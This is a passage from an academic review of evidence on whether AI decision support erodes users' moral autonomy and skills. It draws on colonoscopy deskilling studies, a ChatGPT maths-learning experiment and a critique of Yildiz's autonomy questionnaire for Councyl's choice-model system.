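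Participants who learned the possible consequences disagreed with the robot more and took back more decisions, especially when a decision was more morally sensitive. Knowing who might die gives people a reason to think about the decision itself, while a list of features only explains why the robot acted as it did. This is one of the more encouraging results for designers who want users to think for themselves. But it is evidence of greater involvement and not yet of better judgement, because it isn't clear that participants took back the right decisions.

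### Telling persuasion from deference

Researchers can calculate the two rates only if they know the right answer. They don't know it for the bridge dilemma, which philosophers have debated for decades. So if someone approves of pushing the stranger after reading ChatGPT's advice, researchers can't simply count that as a failure to reject wrong advice. The advice may have led her to consider for the first time that people also die if she refuses to push. If she changes her mind for that reason, she has exercised her moral autonomy, even though the advice prompted the change.

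ChatGPT gave the two groups opposite advice, so at most one of them can have moved towards the truth, if there is a truth to be found. This does not settle whether users deferred to ChatGPT, because each group may have thought carefully about a one-sided case and been badly informed without being deferential.

Whether users are persuaded by advice or simply defer to it matters more for moral questions than for factual ones. No later test shows whether moral advice was right, so a user who defers to a system has no independent track record to justify her trust. She may have other reasons to trust it, such as its having raised considerations she later agreed with, but these depend on her having weighed the system's reasons herself.

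Researchers could separate persuasion from deference by varying the quality of the reasons and keeping the recommendation the same. Suppose doctors must decide whether to keep an unconscious man on a ventilator, and 30% would stop treatment without any advice. Three other groups of doctors read a recommendation to stop. The first group also learns something they could not have guessed, that the man told his sister he dreaded being kept alive by a machine. The second gets an irrelevant reason, such as that the ventilator is due for replacement next year, and the third gets no reason. If 60% of the first group stop treatment but only about 35% of the other two do, most of the effect comes from the reason. If 60% of each group stop, the doctors are deferring to the recommendation.

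Krügel and colleagues compared giving an argument with giving none, but they did not compare good arguments with bad ones. They did vary the adviser's identity, and because ChatGPT and the moral adviser had similar effects, special respect for machines cannot explain the results. But participants in both groups were told that the advice came from an adviser. A better test would add a group that reads the same considerations with no adviser and no recommendation, perhaps as notes in the patient's file. If the considerations persuade this group just as much, people are responding to their content.

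Studies can also separate an adviser's decision from its reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose between AI advisers that agree with them about what to do, about the values behind it, or about both. It cites earlier research suggesting that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less once they agree with its conclusion. A doctor who wants to stop treatment to spare a patient pain may welcome a system that recommends the same, even if its reason is that the bed is expensive. If she accepts that reason without comment, she is not weighing it, but an experiment that counts only changes of mind would miss this because her decision stays the same.

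Researchers could also test this by withdrawing the reason, telling the doctors that the sister had been thinking of a different relative. Doctors who had stopped treatment because of the man's wishes should then reconsider, while those who had deferred to the recommendation would have no particular cause to. Another test is to describe a second patient to whom the same reason applies and see whether the doctors use it without prompting. The finding that the effect in the chatbot experiment lasted two weeks can't replace these tests, because people can hold an opinion for years without remembering why they adopted it.

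Finally, some moral questions are settled. Hardly anyone thinks that a patient's nationality should affect how soon a doctor sees him, or that an official should treat a missing signature as proof of fraud. Researchers can build plainly wrong advice of this kind into a triage task, ask users for a decision before and after they see it, and calculate both rates as they would for scans. Accepting such advice is a mistake on any reasonable moral view. But rejecting it is easy, and a user who does so might still defer to the system on the harder question of who gets the last bed.

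## Do users lose skill when a system advises them?

To find out whether users are losing skill, researchers have to switch the system off and test them without it. Experiments on wrong advice show only what users do while a system is advising them. A doctor who gets better results with a system may have become better or worse at working alone, and her results with it can't show which.

Good evidence would compare people's unaided performance before and after a period of using the system, and would also follow similar people who never had it. Suppose doctors find 90% of the tumours in a set of test scans before their hospital buys a system, and 84% without its help a year later. If doctors at a hospital with no system slipped from 90% to 88% in the same year, the system could account for about four of the six percentage points lost. Worry about losing skill is much easier to document. Lenharo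 (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a 2026 survey of US health workers feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Comparing people with their earlier selves can reveal a loss of skill only if they already had the skill. Beginners normally improve, so a trainee can be better than she was last year and still be far behind where she would have been without the system. Researchers have to compare her with trainees who learned without it.

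The medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran think that never learning to reason is a greater danger than forgetting how, according to *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a report on their Guardian article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They argue that a doctor who has forgotten may be able to relearn the skill, but one who never learned it may not. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, leave some out, and learn from the embarrassment, but now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list.

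### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) tested whether using AI lowers doctors' detection rate when they later work without it.

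In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced a system that marks suspected polyps on the screen. As part of a trial, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with those on the "off" days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

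The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per examination as before.

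The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system, and other conditions also changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, notes that the doctors may have paid less attention to each one. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether this happened.

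The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men, whose smaller drop could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

On days when the system was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is fewer than they had found without any help in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look too good, because the doctors working without it in those trials had already got worse. But haste or a change in the patients would lower detection on both kinds of day. Since AI raised the rate by about 8 points in a meta-analysis of 20 trials, 25.3% is a surprisingly low figure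 for doctors who had started at 28.4%. A loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain it. (After adjustment, the difference between those two figures could be chance.)

### Criticism and replies

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), including Buijsman, accept the result but call it "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study. If a system reliably detects polyps, they argue, doctors may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. They consider this shift harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the system is unavailable or misleading.

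Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more pessimistic in the same exchange of letters. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI helped them, and inferred that the doctors were waiting for the system's marks when they should have been searching for polyps.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and that only well-designed trials could show whether the effect was real. That description seems right, because the fall is well documented but its cause isn't.

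Robert Wachter, who heads a department of medicine in San Francisco, asked Rosenbluth whether the loss of skill, if real, would matter, since doctors have given up many old skills without harm. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad answered that AI needs long-term human supervision because a trained system can get worse as the world changes.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted the examinations, out of 5,013, in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't need laboratory results. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

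| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The apparent gain among the inexperienced doctors disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations, because some doctors did very few in the last phase.

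In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower is outside that range, so the Norwegian trial is evidence against a lasting loss that large, though it could have missed a smaller one. The system also never helped the experienced doctors. If they mostly ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

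The trial is less reassuring about beginners. An average of about seventeen months passed between their first and last phases, and they might be expected to improve in that time. Pedersen and colleagues had no beginners who worked without AI throughout, so they cannot say whether these doctors learned less than they would have without it.

Pedersen and colleagues also note that when the Polish doctors did the unaided examinations, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of skill might therefore appear during use and fade afterwards.

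A Japanese study doesn't fit that explanation very well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and doctors worked both with and without it. In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others showed no significant change. But three years of practice could have improved the doctors anyway, and may have hidden some loss of skill.

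Henry and East drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). In groups of equal size, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, that detecting cancers averaging two centimetres across would hardly depend on AI, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. Either way, a stable adenoma rate is reassuring only if it still measures the skill that protects patients.

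### Learning with a system

The strongest evidence that a system can stop people from acquiring a skill comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised without AI, another with a plain version of ChatGPT, and a third with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer. All three groups later took a test without help.

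During practice, students with plain ChatGPT solved 48% more problems correctly than students without AI, and students with the tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On the test, the plain ChatGPT group scored 17% worse than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

The practice sessions alone would have made both versions look like a great success. Students who had used AI, even the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

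Bastani and colleagues think the students used plain ChatGPT as a crutch. Because students were randomly assigned, it is hard to attribute the results to anything except the software, and the contrast between the two versions shows that design changes the result. But the tutor version only avoided the harm. Students who used it got more answers right in practice, yet later scored no better than those who had worked alone. The experiment also measured learning over only a few sessions, so it provides little evidence about an accountant or a nurse who already has the skill.

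Decision support can leave people better at working alone. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. It covered each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

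The system came from the same manufacturer and product line as the one in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. If both results are right, similar software made experienced doctors worse and beginners better. The beginners may have improved because marks on the screen immediately showed them what they had overlooked, while they still did the searching themselves. Plain ChatGPT, by contrast, let students skip the work altogether. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the beginners to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

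However, the comparison rests on six doctors, and having 6,000 patients doesn't make up for that. Orzeszko and colleagues mention that detection rates among trainees have ranged from 14% to 36%. With three doctors in each group, a five-point gap could easily come from which doctors were in each group.

### From finding polyps to judging what is right

None of these studies measured moral skill. The chatbot experiment that followed people for two weeks came closest to testing a lasting effect, but it recorded which moral judgements they made after a few short conversations and did not test how well they could judge after long use.

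Researchers could test directly for moral deskilling by giving doctors invented case files, without any advice, before their ward gets a system and again two years later. They could count how many morally relevant facts the doctors noticed unprompted, such as that a daughter is speaking for her father without having asked him. Assessors who didn't know which ward a doctor came from could judge each doctor's reasons, and wards without the system would provide a comparison. Until someone does this, the case for moral deskilling depends partly on an inference from other skills.

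The inference from colonoscopy is most plausible if the doctors' attention changed. Doctors with decades of experience are very unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If AI caused the fall, they were probably searching less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI, and cite an experiment in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

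Moral skill also includes noticing morally relevant facts. A doctor whose system flags every patient with a recorded objection to ventilation may stop asking other patients whether they object. This can happen because she is less attentive to what she expects the system to catch, even if she can still reason as well as before about what she finds.

The inference from mathematics to moral skill assumes, as Vallor argues, that people learn moral judgement by practising it and that they get too little practice elsewhere. A student who lets ChatGPT do her algebra is unlikely to practise algebra in daily life, but she will probably have to decide whether to keep a promise. Ordinary life may therefore protect general moral skills better than mathematical ones, but it gives much less practice in specialised decisions, such as when to stop treating a dying patient.

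People also get less feedback on moral decisions. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, and a teacher can mark a test, but a doctor who kept a dying man on a ventilator may never learn whether she was right. If practice without feedback teaches people little, they have less skill to lose when they stop practising. But a decline would also be harder to notice, and a system could correct a beginner's moral judgement only if its designers had already decided what the right answer was.

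The inference may also fail because the system doesn't take over the moral part of the work. A polyp detector does the same job as the doctor's eyes, but a program that estimates a patient's chance of survival doesn't determine whether he would want to survive in the condition he would be left in. A doctor who no longer has to estimate the odds might spend the time asking him, and her moral judgement might improve. But her hospital might use the time to give her more patients instead.

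### What might preserve skill

The most common proposal is regular work without the system. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle some cases entirely without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice", on patients or in simulations, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for doctors in training. None of them offers evidence that the proposal works.

The Polish study is a reason for caution about relying on unaided practice to preserve skill. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, which is far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. Their detection rate in those examinations was lower than before AI arrived. If AI did cause the fall, switching it off on alternate days was not enough to prevent it. In Japan, doctors also divided their work between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided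 performance held up, so unaided practice may help in some conditions.

Perhaps the practice needs feedback. A trainee could list her diagnoses, then see the system's list and find out what she had missed. That would keep the part of the old training that Bajaj and Sakran value, including some of the embarrassment. They suggest that shame may keep trainees from relying on AI too much.

Testing users periodically without the system can detect a loss of skill, but it prevents one only if somebody acts on the result. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. In the Polish data, the rate with AI was about three points higher than the rate without it. A hospital that recorded only the higher figure would not know how its doctors would cope if the system broke down.

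To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need roughly 800 of her unaided examinations from before the system arrived and another 800 from afterwards. The doctors in the Polish study averaged about 76 in total across both periods. Testing doctors on the same recorded examinations, with known polyps, would be more practical, though it would not test how well they handle the camera. A hospital could also test moral skill with invented cases, but many would have no agreed answer, so it would have to assess the doctors' reasons.

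Designers can also change the system itself. Budzyń and colleagues suggest testing whether explanations or cognitive forcing would reduce the loss of skill. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* lists similar ideas, such as delaying the AI's suggestion until the doctor has made her own assessment. It reports that no clinical trial has shown that any of these strategies prevents deskilling.

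Withholding the answer has better support because Bastani and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment, though only on school mathematics. A hospital could give trainees a version of its system that prompts them to state what they have considered and shows a hint before it recommends anything. Trainees would need to use this version on old cases or decisions that can wait, not when a patient is about to collapse.

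Hospitals might also consider who gets the system. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving priority to trainees and doctors early in their careers, because only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with it. Bajaj and Sakran worry most about these same people. The policy would probably benefit patients examined this year. Whether it would also benefit later patients depends on what the trainees can do alone after a few years. A hospital could test this by training some of them without AI and comparing the two groups.

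## Can autonomy be measured by asking users?

To find out whether doctors have lost skill, a hospital has to switch its system off and wait months for enough examinations, whereas a questionnaire takes a few minutes. If users could report how much they still judge for themselves, a developer could check every new version of a system before selling it.

In his 2021 thesis, Yildiz tried to make a questionnaire to measure users' autonomy, because he had found no existing one. Van den Hoven had set out four conditions for a workplace where users cannot check the computer. Yildiz turned these into statements and asked experts who had helped to build a decision-support system how much they agreed with each. Too few experts answered for the results to show much, but a larger survey would have most of the same problems.

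### How the system turns choices into advice

Councyl, the start-up that makes the system, first asks an organisation's experts which criteria matter for a decision. Each criterion must be a number, a category or a yes-or-no question, and the criteria should overlap as little as possible. The experts then make choices in 20 to 40 invented cases. Real cases would be less useful because their criteria tend to go together. For example, patients with poor odds of survival are often also frail, so it would be hard to tell which of the two had influenced the doctor's choice. The drawback of invented cases is that people may choose differently when nothing depends on their answer.

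Councyl then fits what statisticians call a discrete choice model. The model assumes that each option has a certain value for the expert, and that this value has two parts. The systematic part, V, is a weighted sum of the option's scores on the criteria:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the option's score on the first criterion, and β₁ is the weight that the experts give that criterion. The random part covers everything else, including criteria nobody listed and the experts' own inconsistency. Under a standard assumption about how the random part varies, the share of experts expected to choose option A over option B is

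P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))]

where exp(V) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. This is the logit formula. If there are more than two options, the denominator has one term for each.

The woman with cancer who had to choose between an intensive and a mild treatment is an example. Suppose the choices of a hospital's oncologists imply a weight of 0.06 for each percentage point of survival and 0.03 for each point of quality of life.

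| | Intensive treatment | Mild treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving five years | 80% | 50% |
| Quality of life (0 to 100) | 40 | 80 |
| V | 0.06 × 80 + 0.03 × 40 = 6.0 | 0.06 × 50 + 0.03 × 80 = 5.4 |
| exp(V) | 403 | 221 |
| Expected share of oncologists | 403 / 624 = 65% | 221 / 624 = 35% |

Councyl chooses the weights that make the experts' recorded choices most probable. If most of the oncologists had preferred the mild treatment in cases like this one, weights that predict 65% for the intensive treatment would fit their choices badly, and Councyl would give survival a lower weight.

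The user sees the percentage, the relative importance of each criterion, and colours that show which criteria count for or against the option. This is much more than the Dutch benefits officials had. A doctor could redo the whole calculation by hand and see at once that the advice weights a percentage point of survival twice as heavily as a point of quality of life.

### What the percentage means

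The 65% figure is a prediction of how many colleagues would choose the intensive treatment. It does not measure the chance that the treatment will work or show that those colleagues are right. Yildiz himself says that the advice describes how a group behaves, not how well its decisions turn out.

Suppose the oncologists at another hospital give both criteria a weight of 0.05. The intensive treatment then scores 6.0 and the mild one 6.5, so the system predicts that only 38% of them would choose the intensive treatment. The patient and her prognosis are the same, and neither hospital has made a medical error, but a doctor who followed the majority would give her a different treatment at each.

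A doctor might also care about a difference that the percentage doesn't show. Two thirds of her colleagues might firmly favour the intensive treatment while one third firmly oppose it, or all of them might find it a close call and choose the intensive treatment about two times out of three. The formula gives 65% in both cases. If her colleagues are split, she could learn something by talking to one from each side, but if they all find it a close call, there are no opposing sides to consult.

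Scanlon requires an independent reason for relying on colleagues' judgement, which can be hard to find. An intensive care doctor in Amsterdam told Yildiz that his department could not easily tell whether its decisions were good. If doctors refuse a very ill patient a bed and he dies, his death seems to confirm their judgement, but nobody knows whether he would have survived in intensive care. If a whole department shares a mistaken habit, the system will show it as a high percentage.

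Vierhout (2024), in *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*, argues that relying on this system could make moral decisions conservative, especially if people use it to justify their decisions. The Amsterdam doctor gave the example of a new lung cancer treatment that could change which patients should get a bed, leaving the model out of date. The system can learn from later decisions, but this may not help if users mostly follow its advice, because their decisions will then confirm the old weights and the system will seem to describe the department better every year.

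Vierhout also thinks people who rely on the system will leave out motives that are important but hard to identify. She bases her account of morality on the philosopher Mary Midgley, who held that people settle a conflict between motives by thinking about which matters more in their lives as a whole. A weight of 0.06 records the priority that the oncologists' choices imply, but it doesn't show whether any of them has thought about that priority or would defend it.

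Building the model might make experts think about their own principles. Deloitte consultants who worked with Councyl on deciding which public tenders to bid for said they found this part the most valuable. They had to name their criteria, some of which they had never consciously considered, and judge how important each one was. Taking responsibility for one's principles, as Dworkin requires, is easier once one knows what they are. But only the experts who help build the model get this benefit, and a consultant who joins the firm a year later sees only the percentage it produces.

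### From a definition to a questionnaire

Yildiz combines Dworkin's account of moral autonomy with the psychologist Robert Sternberg's model of ethical reasoning. He defines users as morally autonomous if and only if they bear "the responsibility and authority for moral supervision" of both the situation and the system. Moral supervision means recognising the kind of situation, seeing that it has a moral side, and deciding whether that side is significant. The user doesn't have to do all the work but watches the system and takes over when necessary.

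This definition requires less than judging each case. An employer can also grant responsibility and authority by writing them into a job description, so the triage nurse who approves every proposal unread might have both. The definition therefore depends on the conditions Yildiz adds, which concern what users are actually able to do. He divides van den Hoven's four conditions into twelve sub-conditions and tested five of them.

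| Van den Hoven's condition | Sub-conditions | Included in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| No scrutiny | Accessibility of information about the system; tractability | Both |
| Pressure | Time to decide; advice from other people; the type of decision | Advice from other people |
| Error | Flaws in the specification; brittleness; bugs; limits of testing and proof; unpredictable behaviour when systems are combined | None |
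| Closure to questioning | Recognising and developing human expertise; questioning decisions critically | Both |

Yildiz gives two reasons for this selection. Some sub-conditions are hard to ask about, since users can hardly report on bugs that nobody has found. The five he kept also match the advantages that Councyl claims for its system, such as transparency and support for experts. The second reason weakens the selection, because a developer's claims are a poor guide to where its system might fail. For example, Yildiz did not ask about time pressure, although users are well placed to report on it.

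The survey has 24 statements about the system, with four on moral autonomy in general and four on each of the five sub-conditions. It also has six statements about what matters to the user, one for each of these topics. Respondents rate every statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases some of the statements.

| Topic | A statement about the system | The statement about importance |
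|---|---|---|
| Moral autonomy | I feel limited in my choice when I use it | I should not depend on the system alone |
| Accessibility | It lets me understand how the system works | I should have access to all the information it offers |
| Tractability | I can trace the advice back to criteria and weights | I should know the weight of every factor |
| Advice from other people | It encourages my team to exchange ideas | I should always be able to consult colleagues |
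| Human expertise | It improves my professional knowledge | It should help me and my colleagues develop expertise |
| Critical questioning | I can still weigh my choices critically | I should be able to assess independently how the advice came about |

Users are not in a good position to judge some of these statements, such as the one that the system provides enough information to assess its advice critically. A doctor who doesn't realise that the model leaves out an important criterion will agree, because she lacks the information that would lead her to disagree.

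Another item is the statement that using the system does not diminish the user's moral responsibility. Van den Hoven and Rooksby disagree about this, and a respondent who shares Rooksby's view could strongly agree with the statement even if she follows every recommendation without thinking. Researchers would learn about her moral philosophy from her answer, but not about how she works.

### What eleven experts answered

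Yildiz approached about 45 people at three organisations, and 11 completed the survey. They were doctors from two hospitals and the consultants at Deloitte. OLVG in Amsterdam had modelled which Covid-19 patients to admit to intensive care, and the university hospital in Groningen had modelled whether to operate on premature babies with a dangerous bowel disease. Most respondents came from Groningen.

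The statements about the system averaged about 3.85, and the statements about importance averaged about 4.4. The table gives the averages for the five sub-conditions.

| Sub-condition | Rating of the system | Importance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 3.90 | 4.36 | 0.46 |
| Tractability | 3.77 | 4.00 | 0.23 |
| Advice from other people | 3.72 | 4.81 | 1.09 |
| Human expertise | 3.50 | 4.45 | 0.95 |
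| Critical questioning | 3.93 | 4.27 | 0.34 |

The system scored lowest on human expertise. Respondents were lukewarm about whether it would improve their team's skills, and Yildiz reports that most of them thought it would make new experts harder to recognise. The Deloitte consultants he interviewed before the survey similarly feared that colleagues who relied on the system too much would lose their "industry sensitivity", a feel for the field that comes from making such decisions oneself. They also thought it could help less experienced colleagues learn faster.

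Yildiz uses the last column to show which improvements are most urgent, but the two kinds of statement do not measure the same thing on one scale, so a large difference is not necessarily a shortcoming of the system. Nearly everyone agreed that they should always be able to consult colleagues. They agreed less that the system gives them the opportunity to do so, which is unsurprising, because a doctor can walk down the corridor to consult a colleague. The largest difference in the table may therefore have little to do with the system.

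Yildiz found statistically significant differences for accessibility, advice from other people and human expertise. His p-values are those of a test for two separate groups of 11 people, although the same 11 people gave both sets of ratings. He also compared an average of four statements with a single statement, which he acknowledges is unbalanced.

The respondents had little experience of using the system because no organisation had yet adopted it, so they were rating how they imagined it would affect them. To give them an impression of it, the questionnaire linked to demonstrations about job applicants, permits and insurance applications. A surgeon who decides whether to operate on babies might have based her answers on software for selecting job applicants.

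The respondents were also unusual users because Yildiz had invited people who took part in the choice experiments. The "colleagues" whose choices the system predicts therefore included the respondents themselves. Someone whose judgement went into a model has less reason to feel restricted by it than a newcomer does.

The developer, Councyl, was also closely involved. Delft's record of Yildiz's thesis lists Councyl as its sponsor, and Caspar Chorus, one of his three supervisors, represented the company. The questionnaire referred to "our technology" and gave a Councyl email address for questions. Respondents had worked with the company, so they may have wanted to be kind. Yildiz promised to anonymise their answers, but he asked for their employer, job, years of service, education and age group. With 11 respondents, those details would be enough to identify several of them.

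### Why the answers could not validate the survey

If the survey works as Yildiz intended, a person who agrees with one statement about tractability should tend to agree with the other three. He checked this with principal component analysis, a method for finding patterns, called components, in which the scores of several statements rise and fall together. He set the software to extract six components, hoping they would correspond to moral autonomy and its five sub-conditions.

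None of them did. Before such an analysis, researchers normally run two checks, the Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure and Bartlett's test, to see whether the data are suitable. The software could not compute either.

The cause is the number of respondents. If only two people had responded, a single component, the difference between them, would account for all the variation in their answers. Each further respondent can add at most one component, so eleven respondents allow at most ten independent components, however many statements they rate. Ten is too few to separate 24 statements.

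The small sample also explains why the six components together accounted for 86% of the variation in the answers. Only ten components were possible, and the software always extracts the largest first. If 11 people had answered all 24 statements at random, six components would still have explained roughly 84% of the variation, according to a standard approximation for random data.

Yildiz then kept the 15 statements that fitted the new components best, repeated the analysis, and got 91.6%. Random answers to 15 statements would give about 90%, even if nobody had first picked out the ones that went together.

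He gave the new groups of statements names such as "choice reflection" and "knowledge interchange". One group combines statements that the system offers correct and relevant information and that it improves discussion between colleagues, which have no obvious connection. Two of the six groups also scored below 0.6 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the statements in a group correlate. The usual minimum is 0.7.

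Yildiz says that the result is inconclusive and that the survey needs a much larger sample, but he still presents the 15 statements as a validated version that other researchers can use. Those researchers would do better to start from the original 24 statements, since those are at least based on a theory.

He also plotted respondents' ratings of their moral autonomy against their ratings of each sub-condition. Van den Hoven's view implies that users who find the system more accessible should feel more autonomous, but the line for accessibility sloped slightly downwards. With only 11 respondents, neither this line nor the rising lines for some of the other sub-conditions are evidence for or against van den Hoven's view.

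### Feeling autonomous and being autonomous

A survey measures whether users feel autonomous, and people can lose their moral autonomy without feeling any different. Surveying a thousand users would solve the statistical problems but not this one.

The experiments on moral advice showed how easily users can overestimate their own autonomy. Most people who read ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem thought it had not influenced them, and many participants in the Dutch triage simulation felt responsible even though they gave up their own opinions. Both groups would probably have rated their autonomy highly.

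Suppose two doctors use Councyl's system for a year. The first agrees with nearly every recommendation. The advice never seems to get in her way because she no longer forms her own view, so she rates her autonomy 5. The second decides for herself before she looks at the percentage. She often disagrees with it and finds it uncomfortable to go against 80% of her colleagues. She says she sometimes feels limited and rates her autonomy 3. A developer who tried to raise the average score would make the system more suitable for the first doctor.

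Ratings could even fall when a system improves. If Councyl hid the weights, a doctor might never realise how much of the decision the system had made for her. Once she sees them, she may notice that the advice rests on a priority she does not share, and feel less in control. Yet she is better placed to judge for herself, because she can now object to that priority.

Psychologists have scales for autonomy too, but many of them have the same limitation. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) includes a scale on which users report, among other things, whether a technology offers useful choices or feels controlling. It is based on self-determination theory, in which people are autonomous when they act willingly and in line with their own goals. That is a sensible measure for an exercise app, but a doctor who willingly follows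 a system whose advice she has never examined would also score well.

Asking users is still useful because they know things that nobody else can easily observe, such as whether they had time to think, whether a colleague was available, and whether their manager would have questioned them for rejecting the advice. Users can report these circumstances without being aware of their own deference. A hospital could ask about all three after a particular shift, while memories are fresh.

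Open questions also bring out things that ratings miss. The Deloitte consultants said that they would not lose their moral responsibility by using the system more, but that once they felt comfortable with it, they might let it make a first selection of tenders without reading each one thoroughly. They accepted that they would lose some responsibility this way, but thought it mattered little at such an early stage. A five-point scale might have recorded only their agreement that they could still take responsibility for their choices.

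Researchers can also ask users to explain their decisions. This helps distinguish a doctor who says "most of my colleagues would do it" from one who says that the patient wants to be well enough to attend her daughter's wedding. People can invent reasons after deciding, so a good answer doesn't prove that the reason came first. But a doctor who can only cite what her colleagues would do is probably not judging for herself, even if she rates her autonomy highly on a scale.

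### From what users value to what is right

Suppose that 500 doctors had responded to the statements about importance and the averages were the same, with tractability lowest of the five sub-conditions. It still wouldn't follow that designers should give tractability the least attention.

Noëmi Manders-Huits made this objection to value-sensitive design in *What Values in Design?* (2011). She argues that the method does not explain how to combine empirical findings about people with conceptual work on values. Designers who use it therefore risk the naturalistic fallacy, concluding that something is good merely because people want or approve of it. The method also lacks an ethical theory to help designers when values conflict. She concludes that designers need an ethical starting point they can state and justify.

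For example, a survey of Dutch tax officials might have found that they valued speed and clear instructions above all. A designer with no ethical starting point could then have given them a faster risk score with no reasons attached, and reported that it met the users' values very well.

A defender of value-sensitive design could reply that Friedman, Kahn and Borning use a separate conceptual investigation, not surveys, to settle which values matter. Yildiz likewise took his conditions from philosophers before he asked anyone to rate them, and he warns against inferring values from facts. On this view, the doctors' ratings show how well a system meets a standard justified on other grounds.

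The reply works for the ratings of the system but less well for the ratings of importance, because Yildiz uses the importance ratings to decide which improvements are urgent, and so they help to set the standard. The reply also leaves open what a conceptual investigation should do when values conflict. If detailed explanations slow doctors down and some patients suffer as a result, an analysis of what "autonomy" means will not show how much delay is acceptable.

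Choosing an ethical theory would not end the argument either, because designers would have to defend their choice. A utilitarian would compare the harm done by delays with the harm done by unchecked mistakes, while a Kantian might insist that nobody should impose a decision they cannot give a reason for. But Manders-Huits asks only that designers state and justify their starting point, which they can do without first settling the dispute between the two theories.

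Evaluations of decision support could start from the premise that people who must answer for a decision need to be able to give their own reasons for it. Tractability then matters even if users rate it as unimportant. A low rating would be a reason to talk to the users. They may not have realised that a patient's family could ask them how the advice came about, or may know that they never have time to look into it.

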